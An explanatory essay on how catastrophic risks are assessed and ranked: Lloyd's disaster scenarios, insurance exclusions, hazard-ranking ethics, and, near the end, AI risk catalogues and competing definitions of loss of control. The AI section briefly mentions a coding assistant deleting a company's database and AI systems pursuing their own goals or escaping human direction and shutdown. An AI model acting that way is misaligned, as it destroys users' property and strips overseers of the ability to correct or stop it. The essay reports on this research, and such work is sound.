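Insurers can prepare for a disaster without agreeing on its probability. At Lloyd's of London, a market where groups called syndicates sell insurance, each syndicate has to estimate what it would lose in a fixed set of disasters. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, published by Lloyd's, lists 11 compulsory types of scenario for 2026. Nine are natural disasters, such as a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake and a British flood, and the other two are terrorism and cyber risks. Lloyd's adds up these estimates to see whether one event could hurt the whole market.

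The scenarios also limit how much risk a syndicate can take. For syndicates with their own internal models, the Lloyd's guidelines for 2026 cap losses before reinsurance in most scenarios at 80% of capital plus expected profit, and losses after reinsurance at 30%. A syndicate whose capital and expected profit total £100 million could lose up to £80 million in the Florida windstorm if reinsurers would pay at least £50 million of it. The percentages are the same for every scenario they cover, so underwriters who disagree about how often such a storm happens can still apply the rule.

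The choice of scenarios is therefore very important, because a syndicate could meet every limit and still fail in a disaster that nobody had put on the list. Lloyd's partly addresses this by having each syndicate describe two further events that threaten it and that the other scenarios miss. But for syndicates with their own models, the limits do not apply to those two events, which may be the ones that outsiders understand least.

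The list is changing. In January 2026 a committee of underwriters was reviewing work on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" of credit failures, according to Lloyd's Market Association's *Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026). Lloyd's also uses a separate return to collect forecasts of exposure to war and to nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological events.

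Lloyd's has also published scenarios of worldwide disruption with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They are meant to help people think about possible futures, and Lloyd's keeps them separate from the compulsory exercise. In one scenario, extreme weather causes food and water shortages that cost the world economy $5 trillion over five years (Reggiori Wilkes, Reuters, 2023). This figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $3 trillion to $17.6 trillion.

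Where a regional disaster would be worst in that scenario depends on how loss is measured. Extreme weather centred on Greater China would cause the largest dollar loss, at $4.6 trillion. If the weather struck the Caribbean, the region would lose 19% of its output over five years, which is much less in dollars but would cause severe hardship for the people affected.

### Excluded perils and state backstops

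Ordinary property policies exclude war and nuclear accidents, and some insurers now also exclude losses from AI. An insurer can cover house fires because few of its customers have one in the same year. A war could damage most of their houses at once, and no affordable premium would raise enough to pay the claims. It therefore makes sense for insurers to exclude such dangers, and the financial module then records a loss of zero.

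Someone still has to bear the losses that private insurers don't cover. Before the Second World War, British insurers refused to cover war damage to buildings on land, so in 1941 the government set up a compulsory scheme that owners paid into and the state backed. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it caps their total liability. Congress would have to decide how to handle losses above the cap.

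Terrorism cover is now mostly a partnership between insurers and governments. British insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after Irish republican bombings in London, and the Treasury guarantees that it can pay its claims. In the United States, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible if the attack is large enough to qualify. If the deductible is $100 million and the claims come to $600 million, the insurer pays $200 million and the government pays $400 million. The scheme doesn't cover industry-wide losses above $100 billion a year.

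A model run for an American insurer would therefore show a loss of $200 million for that attack, although the insured damage was $600 million. The smaller figure is correct for the insurer's accounts, but a finance ministry also needs to count the government's $400 million share. Neither figure includes the losses of people who had no insurance.

Exclusions can also fail in court. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war because Western governments had blamed Russia for it, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled, against insurers' objections, that many policies covered businesses closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Modellers can simulate a virus well and still get the loss wrong if they misjudge how a court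 will read a contract.

Insurance policies usually exclude many of the dangers that worry existential-risk scholars. Nuclear war falls under both the war and nuclear exclusions, and many business policies now exclude pandemics. The hazards that insurers model best, such as hurricanes and river floods, hardly appear in Ord's table.

### How models did against real disasters

Before insurers used models, one rule of thumb for estimating the worst case was to double the largest loss so far, according to The Actuary's *Insights*. Hurricane Andrew discredited such methods when it hit Florida in 1992. Soon after landfall, modellers projected that it could cost insurers as much as $13 billion. Companies that relied on past claims did not believe this, but the final cost was $15.5 billion, and several insurers became insolvent. Even the top of the modellers' range was about 16% too low, though it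 was much closer than the doubters' expectations.

Flooding from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 caused more losses than the wind did, according to the NAIC, and modellers afterwards began to include such secondary effects, along with evacuation, demand surge and political pressure on insurers. Smaller or secondary hazards have since become more important. Swiss Re (2026) found that wildfires, thunderstorms and other secondary perils caused 92% of insured losses from natural disasters in 2025, when no hurricane hit the American mainland.

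Four modelling firms estimated the insured losses from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Insurance Journal's *Moody’s RMS Adds to LA Fires Insured Loss Estimates* (2025) reported $20–30 billion from Moody's RMS and $35–45 billion from CoreLogic, now called Cotality. A few days later, Verisk (2025) estimated $28–35 billion. Karen Clark & Company estimated close to $28 billion, according to Artemis' *LA wildfires*. Munich Re later estimated about $40 billion, which only CoreLogic's range included.

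Part of the gap came from what the firms counted. Verisk left out smoke damage and covered only the two largest fires, while Moody's RMS included smoke damage and covered five fires (Carrier Management, 2025). But Moody's RMS produced the lower range, so these differences cannot explain all of the disagreement.

These tests are also easier than predicting a disaster, because the firms already knew that the fires had happened and roughly where they had burned. The firms were therefore testing their data on buildings and damage, not their estimates of how often such fires happen. Verisk notes that the losses fell within the range its models had simulated. This is only mildly reassuring, because a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years contains so many bad years that only an extraordinary real year would fall outside its range.

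### Checking the rare end of the curve

Modellers check the parts of a model separately. They can compare simulated winds with measurements from weather stations, and damage functions with claims from past storms. Verisk's *About Catastrophe Models* says the firm verifies every component against historical events, tests the complete model for bias and has outside scientists review it. Verisk has an interest in describing its models this way, though customers and regulators can run some of the same checks.

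The yearly rate of extreme losses is much harder to verify. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) compares an openly described model of German windstorms with industry losses from 1999 to 2020. In ten of those 22 years, no storm cost insurers more than €200 million, the minimum for inclusion in the data, so only 12 years have a loss to compare with the model. A 22-year record has about a 10% chance of including a 1-in-200-year loss.

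Longer records help, but estimates for the most extreme losses can still be wrong. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) fits several statistical curves to American hurricane damage from 1900 to 1999, adjusted for later growth, and tests them on the years that followed. All the curves predicted well how often damage would exceed $50 billion. For thresholds of $100 billion and above, two common curves gave probabilities that were too low, as did counting past cases. Another curve's probabilities tended to be too high at $150 billion and $200 billion. The two best curves did well at every threshold, but an analyst in 1999 would have had trouble identifying them, because the curves differed mainly at sizes with very few past cases.

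Models of existential risks are even harder to check. A hurricane modeller who gets the rate of large storms wrong may find out within a few decades and can then revise the model. Extinction researchers can test only some steps in their models. For example, they can measure how smoke from large wildfires rises and spreads before they estimate how much sunlight a nuclear war would block. But there has never been a nuclear winter, so they cannot check their estimates of how many harvests would fail or whether governments would share the remaining food.

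## How the ranking rule changes the order of hazards

A compiler who has a probability and a death toll for every hazard still needs a rule for ranking them. The most common proposal is to multiply the two and rank hazards by expected deaths. This requires deciding whose deaths count, over what period, and whether a death in the next century counts as much as one this year.

### Three hazards in a country of 70 million

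Suppose a country of 70 million people faces a heatwave (A), a severe pandemic (B) and a catastrophe that leaves no survivors (C).

| Hazard | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 5 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 1 in 50 | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 70 million | 70 |

Ranking by likelihood puts A first and C last. This suits an ambulance service, which will deal with A many times and probably never with C. Likelihood estimates are also most reliable for frequent events. But the rule ignores harm, so a hazard that killed one person every year would rank above all three.

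Ranking by the worst outcome puts C first. John Rawls defended this type of rule, called maximin, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He meant it for people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own place in it or how likely each place is. The rule is attractive when nobody can estimate probabilities and the worst outcome is intolerable. John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who lived by maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. Maximin also ranks all hazards that kill everyone equally, so a one-in-a-million catastrophe would tie with a one-in-a-billion one.

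Ranking by expected deaths puts B first, then C, then A. Its advantage is that it uses all the information in the table and counts every death equally. Over a long period, or across many similar countries, following it should save the most lives. That argument is weaker for C, which can happen only once, so its deaths will never average out at 70 a year.

Some philosophers would ignore C because it is so improbable. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) both argue that a rational person may disregard sufficiently tiny probabilities, since otherwise a large enough imaginary harm could dominate every decision. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000. C's chance is below that over a single year but about one in 5,000 over two centuries, so whether it counts depends on the period chosen. The 2019 guide to the British assessment generally required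 a yearly chance of at least one in 100,000, which would have excluded C before the ranking.

### Boyd and Wilson's six risks

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson tested how much such choices affect the ranking of risks in a study published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in March 2023. They invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they varied the scenario (a challenging version of each hazard or the worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3% a year) and the decision rule. The order of the six risks changed in seven of the eight analyses.

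Boyd and Wilson made up the risks, so their result shows that the order can change easily, but not how often it would change in a real register. The result still puts the burden on officials to state their assumptions, which Boyd and Wilson say are often opaque to the people who use the rankings.

If the yearly chances of the three hazards stay constant, lengthening the horizon from one year to 50 multiplies the expected deaths from each by roughly 50 and does not change their order. But if C comes from a new technology and its chance doubles every five years, its expected deaths over 50 years are about 480,000, against 200,000 for B, although B is far ahead in the first year. A 3% discount rate narrows C's lead, to about 141,000 against 106,000, because most of C's expected deaths come late in the period.

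The choice of scenario can also reverse the order. Planners might represent B by an extreme pandemic that has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance and kills five million people. Its expected deaths would be 50, fewer than C's 70. Milder and much likelier pandemics would no longer count toward B's position.

Boyd and Wilson also plotted their six risks by likelihood and impact. Three of them cluster towards the top right, where the highest priorities go in a risk matrix, yet one of the three has 20 times the expected deaths of another. A reader could perhaps work out that difference from labelled logarithmic axes, but not from coloured cells. Boyd and Wilson would replace the matrix with a numerical ranking by expected harm, once people have agreed on the scenarios, period and discount rate. That would remove the distortion from broad bands, but people also need to agree to rank by expected harm.

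### The catastrophes that registers omit

A ranking rule cannot raise the priority of a hazard that is missing from the list. Boyd and Wilson examined five national risk assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in them. In a February 2023 report, Kevin Kohler reached a similar conclusion about nine assessments. Norway's assessment has one sentence on how a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but does not discuss the effects on the rest of the world.

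Boyd and Wilson made deliberately conservative estimates of expected deaths. They counted only the existential versions of each catastrophe, leaving out milder and likelier ones, and only the deaths of people already alive. Even over a single year, several of these risks had higher expected deaths than any risk that national assessments commonly include. Several also exceeded all the usual natural hazards combined.

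Ord's estimates for the century make this plausible for some hazards but not others. If each of his existential catastrophes killed everyone, which exaggerates the deaths, engineered pandemics would cause about 24,000 expected deaths a year in a country of 70 million, six times as many as B. Nuclear war would cause about 700, and a supervolcanic eruption about 70, the same as C. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from engineered pathogens was far less likely, and their median implies about 90 expected deaths a year. Boyd and Wilson's conclusion therefore requires no unusual moral premise, but it does require fairly high probabilities for the few hazards on which forecasters disagree most.

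Boyd and Wilson defend using such probabilities, despite their uncertainty, because registers already contain very uncertain ones. The Swiss assessment of 2015 gave a severe solar storm a yearly chance of 1 in 80, and the 2020 edition gave the same storm 1 in 1,700, which cut its expected harm by a factor of 21. Uncertainty is a reason to print a range rather than leave a hazard out, because leaving it out has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a probability of zero.

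A better defence is that emergency responders could do little about human extinction. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention may have no other list to consult. Hilton interviewed twelve civil servants and told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the British assessment did not sufficiently explore low-probability, high-impact risks. In a later article, Boyd and Wilson were still urging planners to include large nuclear conflicts, very large volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics.

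Boyd and Wilson think appeals to the distant future may make it harder to get these risks assessed at all. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that ordinary government cost-benefit analysis would justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. But the rank of a hazard as improbable as C relative to B depends heavily on whether later generations count.

### People who may never exist

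If C kills everyone, it also prevents every later birth. If the country would otherwise have had 100 more generations of 70 million people, the loss from C is 7.07 billion lives, and its expected loss rises from 70 a year to 7,070, above B's 4,000. B's expected loss stays the same if the population recovers, because later generations are then as large as they would have been. C overtakes B once at least 57 later generations are counted, or about 1,700 years at 30 years per generation.

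The case for counting possible future people is that a good life is worth having whenever it begins. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly, so the welfare of merely possible people seems to matter at least when it is bad. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), adds an argument against treating new lives as neutral. If adding a person with a good life or a person with an excellent life makes the world neither better nor worse, the two additions must be equally good, which is false because the excellent life is better.

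The case against counting possible future lives begins with Jan Narveson's remark in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Someone who is never born has no complaint and misses nothing. Defenders of this view can answer Broome by saying that a world with an extra person is not comparable to a world without one, so the two additions need not be equally good. Johann Frick argued in 2017 that we can have strong reasons to want humanity to survive without counting the happiness of everyone who might live. On his view, C deserves more weight than its 70 expected deaths alone would give it, but the extra weight does not grow with the number of later generations.

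A compiler who is unsure could give later people less weight than living people. With 100 later generations, C still ranks above B if each later person gets at least 56% of the weight of a living person.

### Discounting lives

Governments already give future benefits less weight in their spending decisions. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which supplements the British manual for appraising public projects, builds a discount rate from four numbers:

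*r* = *δ* + *L* + *μg* = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%) = 3.5%

Here *δ* is pure time preference, or impatience, and *L* is an allowance for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks. The last term reflects growing wealth. If people become 2% richer every year, an extra pound will do less for people in the future than it does for people today.

Suppose the country has a new generation every 30 years without end, and C's loss in each later generation is discounted at a constant rate *r*. C's expected loss is then

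70 / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻³⁰)

| Yearly discount rate | C's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 109 |
| 3% | 119 |
| 1.5% | 194 |
| 1% | 271 |

At a discount rate of 3.5%, an endless series of later generations adds only 39 to the 70 expected deaths of living people. C stays below B at every rate in the table and passes it only if the rate is below about 0.06% a year. The Treasury lowers its standard rate to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75, but even if the 2.5% rate then continued for ever, C would total only about 114.

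The 3.5% rate is hard to defend for deaths, because more than half of it reflects growing wealth. The Treasury accepts that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people grow richer, so it discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%, which covers only impatience and the allowance for catastrophes.

At a constant 3.5% discount rate, one death today would outweigh a billion deaths 610 years from now. Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the date of a harm has no moral importance in itself. The Stern Review of climate economics raised the same objection in 2006. In response, the Treasury has officials repeat any appraisal that covers more than 50 years with *δ* set to zero.

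Supporters of discounting can appeal to special obligations. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2022 that a generation might similarly be allowed to favour those closest to it. Kenneth Arrow had warned that treating all generations equally could require the present one to give up most of its income for its many successors. These arguments support some partiality, but not a constant annual discount rate. They also seem better suited to deciding how much people must sacrifice than to measuring how bad a catastrophe would be.

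In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a standard discount rate of 3%, and 1.5% for projects such as pandemic preparedness that bring the most benefit when society is in serious trouble. They reasoned that help is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poorer. They kept *δ* at 0.5% but acknowledged that good evidence on it is scarce. They also advised against using any standard rate beyond 125 years, where tiny changes in assumptions have huge effects, and recommended that officials analyse projects with longer-term effects individually. The Treasury announced the cut to 3% in September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

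### Thorstad's argument about background risk

Even someone who doesn't discount future lives just because they come later should discount them somewhat for the chance that a different catastrophe will kill everyone first. This background risk is central to the philosopher David Thorstad's argument in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that we should maximise expected value, but he argues that the usual calculations still exaggerate the benefit of reducing existential risk.

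The effect on C is large. The table again includes a new generation every 30 years without end, discounted only for the chance that something other than C has already caused extinction.

| Chance of extinction from other causes | C's expected loss | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% per century | 1,081 | Lower |
| 0.1% per year | 2,367 | Lower |
| 0.01% per year | 23,367 | Higher |

The more dangerous the world is, the less C matters, because there is less of a future for it to destroy. C ranks above B only if the background risk is below about 5.7% per century. A background risk equal to Ord's total of one in six, repeated every century, would leave C at about 1,300, even if every catastrophe in that total meant extinction.

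In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets out the general result with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century has the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. Suppose we cut this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth as much as a century like this one, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

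Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to prioritising existential risk. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. Even a 90% cut in the risk of every future century would be worth only 45 centuries at a starting risk of 20%. These gains are large but far below the astronomical figures some longtermists cite.

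One such figure is Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He multiplied 10⁻⁸ by the 10¹⁶ people who could live on Earth over the next billion years. Thorstad objects that the reduction applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to bring the risk below two in a million per century and keep it there. Even this small reduction in total risk would therefore require an enormous improvement, most of which would have to take place long after everyone now alive had died.

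Thorstad also recalculates Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's well-known estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and used three models of how likely a biological catastrophe is. The table shows the cost per year of life saved, first in their version and then with a total extinction risk of 20% per century. In the last column, the spending reduces biological risk only in the present century.

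| Model of biological risk | Original estimate | With background risk | With benefits this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 2 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 3 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. Biosecurity costs more than that in almost every corrected estimate. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so the spending would still be worthwhile under model 1 after both corrections, and might be under model 3. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that existential risk should come before every other cause more than it weakens the claim that governments should spend more on it.

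His remaining objection is that calculations like Bostrom's assume the Earth will stay as full as it can be. Demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below a billion, in which case extinction would prevent fewer future lives.

### Replies to Thorstad

The most important reply is that risk may not stay constant. Ord and others think humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which better institutions and technology will make extinction very unlikely. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Humanity can then expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds about 200 expected centuries. Under constant risk, the same cut would add only a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, the cut still adds about 82.

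Thorstad agrees that this would rescue the argument but thinks the hypothesis has little support. The fall in risk would have to be very large, happen fairly soon and last for an extremely long time. Future people would have to handle both today's dangers and any new ones they invent.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that risk will never fall close to zero. The example supports this. Someone who gives the five-century time of perils only a 1% chance should value the cut at about 0.9 centuries, nine times the figure from the simple model, and a 1% chance of the shorter period raises the value to about 2.1 centuries. This is a strong reply to anyone who is confident that risk will remain high, but it makes the result depend on a small probability of an enormous future, and Smith and Monton distrust results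 that depend on such probabilities.

Another reply is that background risk may be lower than Thorstad's examples assume. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. The choice of rate determines the order of B and C, since C's expected loss is 2,367 at 0.1% and 23,367 at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the losses rather than the rates. The average loss is 12,867, which puts C well ahead, because safe futures contain so many more people that they dominate the average.

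None of this affects Boyd and Wilson's conservative estimates, which count only people now alive. Thorstad's models show that a high extinction risk lowers the value of the long-run future, but a high extinction risk also makes people alive today more likely to die. A government that cares only about living citizens should therefore worry more as the risk rises, while the value of reducing it for later generations may stay the same or fall.

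### Deaths that come together

Many people regard one disaster that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. The single disaster may destroy a town's families, schools and hospitals at once, leaving nobody to help the survivors. A large enough disaster can also end a language or a way of life.

A ranking can give clustered deaths extra weight by raising the number killed to a power before multiplying by the probability. B ranks first for any power between about 0.3 and 1.7, so only a strong aversion to large disasters puts C above it. With a power of 2, C scores about six times as high as B.

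The opposing argument is that each victim loses just as much by dying alone as with others. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a dislike of large disasters can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a danger threatens two islanders. In one version, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. In the other, a known islander is certain to die and the other is safe. The expected number of deaths is one either way. The coin toss shares the risk equally, but someone who most wants to avoid the larger disaster must prefer the version in which one person is sure to die.

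Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture why accidents disturb people. A small accident at a new type of plant may matter a great deal if it suggests that worse ones will follow. Scoring the destruction of communities, or the warning that an accident provides, as a separate harm would be clearer than folding it into an exponent on the number of deaths.

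### Foreigners' deaths

If C kills everyone on Earth, it causes about 8,300 expected deaths a year, not 70. If B is a domestic disaster, C then ranks above it without any appeal to later generations, as long as foreigners count for at least 48% as much as citizens. But if B is a pandemic that kills the same share of people everywhere, it causes about 474,000 expected deaths a year worldwide and stays ahead of C by the same ratio as before.

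Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference to our duty to prevent suffering and death. Most governments reject this in practice, and David Miller has defended special obligations to fellow nationals, who share institutions and a common life. Robert Goodin offered a more limited defence in 1988, arguing that each state looks after its own people because dividing up a general duty to everyone is the best way to fulfil it.

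Goodin's argument works well for floods, since each government knows its own rivers. It gives much less reason to ignore foreigners when one country's action could protect the whole world. Suppose the world's population were divided into about 119 countries of 70 million people each. If each government counted only its own citizens, it would count less than 1% of the benefit of preventing C, and all of them might spend too little.

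### Unequal effects within a population

Ranking by expected deaths also does not take into account who dies. Suppose A always strikes the same 10,000 outdoor workers. Each year, each worker has a 1 in 500 chance of dying from A, while an average citizen has a 1 in 17,500 chance of dying from B and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying from C. A rule that gives priority to the person in greatest danger would put A first.

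T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives some support for such a rule. It judges principles by the objections each individual could make, without adding up small complaints from many people. An outdoor worker has a stronger complaint about A than anyone has about C. But the rule could favour one worker at high risk over millions of people at slightly lower risk, and most people would think the number of people at risk matters at some point.

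Parfit's "priority view" gives extra weight to people who are worse off but still adds up the benefits. British officials can already do something similar with money. Freeman and Groom recommend weights under which a pound for someone with half the average income counts about 2.4 times as much as a pound for someone with average income. Applying the same weight to deaths is more controversial, because it would make a poor person's death count for more than a rich person's. With that weight, A's score would rise only from 20 to 48, still below C's. For A to rank above C, the workers would have to count for more than 3.5 times as much as other people. For A to rank above B, they would have to count for more than 200 times as much.

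### Which rankings hold

The table ranks the three hazards under each assumption, using expected deaths among living citizens unless a row lists a different measure.

| Assumption | Order |
|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | A, B, C |
| Worst outcome alone | C, B, A |
| Expected deaths | B, C, A |
| 100 later generations, undiscounted | C, B, A |
| Endless later generations, discounted at 3.5% | B, C, A |
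| Endless later generations, 20% background risk per century | B, C, A |
| Endless later generations, 0.01% background risk per year | C, B, A |
| Foreigners count, B is domestic | C, B, A |
| Foreigners count, B is worldwide | B, C, A |
| Number of deaths squared | C, B, A |
| Greatest danger to any individual | A, B, C |

B never ranks last, and it ranks above A on every rule that considers how many people die. No plausible weight for poverty changes that. A government can therefore prepare for severe pandemics without first settling its population ethics. C also ranks above A in most rows, but that order is less secure, because a moderate extra weight for A's victims would reverse it and a cut-off for small probabilities would remove C altogether.

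Only the order of B and C depends on contested values. C comes first for someone who counts many later generations almost equally and expects humanity to survive long if it escapes C. B comes first for someone who counts only living citizens, or who discounts later lives at any rate the Treasury uses. A compiler who publishes either order without stating the assumption behind it is still favoring one set of values over another.

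Differences in probability estimates could change the order just as much. B's expected deaths are 57 times C's, so C would come first by that measure if its true yearly chance were more than 1 in 17,500. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates for engineered pathogens differed by a factor of 100, which is enough to reverse the order even among people who agree on every moral question.

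## How AI risks are listed and rated today

Toby Ord's table gives AI one line and one probability. Most people who catalogue AI risks now list many separate harms, including discrimination, fraud, job losses and weapons, and few of them estimate probabilities. They also disagree about basic terms. For example, if a coding assistant deletes a company's database, that counts as a loss of control under one official definition but not under another.

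### The AI Risk Repository

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database first released in 2024. They compiled it by searching for existing lists of AI risks and copying out the entries (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). The current version, from March 2026, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

Their searches found 17,288 articles. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from each decision and moves the articles most likely to be relevant up the queue. They stopped once relevant articles stopped appearing, which left 9,343 unscreened. The software had ranked one of the four papers they already considered essential several thousand places down the queue, so they switched to a second model, which found it within two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added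 31 that experts recommended up to December 2025.

The team excluded documents that were not in English, covered a single industry or dealt with only one kind of risk. The database would therefore omit a book on AI and biological weapons but include an entry from a general list that gave the subject one line.

Slattery and colleagues sort the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy classifies them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI is deployed. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

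| Domain | Examples of subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, toxic content |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information, loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power, inequality, AI races |
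| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, AI welfare |

The team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and the first six domains closely follow it. The team added the seventh largely for entries that did not fit the first six, and that domain includes much of what worries existential-risk scholars.

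The counts show which risks these documents discuss. AI systems are the cause in 42% of the entries the team could classify, and humans in 38%. Most entries (62%) concern harm after deployment, and only 13% concern harm before it. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains. Only 3% of documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and 7% discuss risks from interactions among several AI systems.

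The counts do not show how likely or severe a risk is, and the database records neither. The counts also don't show how many different risks there are, because a document that divides privacy into five categories adds five entries, and the next document may add the same five again. Weidinger is the first author of three of the 74 documents, and three other researchers are each the first author of two, so some authors count more than once. A single reviewer classified each entry, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would classify the entries the same way.

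Slattery and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but overlook them in one suggestion, that regulators use training requirements for the share of risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for the share that come from AI. Matching remedies to causes is sensible, but dividing a budget by those shares would be a mistake, because a category that accounts for 40% of the database's entries could cause almost none of the harm or nearly all of it.

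### Rating the 24 risks

Some of the same researchers have since asked experts to supply the missing ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 participants rated the severity of risks within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI safeguards and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

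| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

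The study's headline list gives the five risks with the highest mean severity. It includes false information but not AI pursuing its own goals, although the experts thought the latter more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would rank AI pursuing its own goals above false information. The five means differ by only 0.05 of a point, too little to say much about their order.

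The most quoted result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten kinds of harm that the experts considered, including physical harm, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democratic norms. More than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths. Verisk estimates that natural disasters cost insurers $171 billion in an average year. A risk could therefore be among the 18 even if experts thought it very unlikely to kill a million people.

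Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different harms may not represent equally bad outcomes. A $50 billion loss seems to fall between categories, since they describe "severe" losses as running up to $10 billion and catastrophic ones as starting above $100 billion.

A reader also can't add the 18 probabilities together. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Several of the risks clearly overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

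The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems. Experts who rated AI welfare were told to adapt the human and civil rights column, which they found difficult, and the researchers left these ratings out of their main charts. The scale's design therefore largely determined how the study treated the contested question of whether an AI system can be a victim.

### What counts as losing control

None of the repository's 24 subdomains is called "loss of control", though legislators and security officials increasingly use the term. Subdomains on AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities and loss of human agency each cover part of the concept. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition and found none.

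Two definitions of loss of control came out of long consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, covers only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

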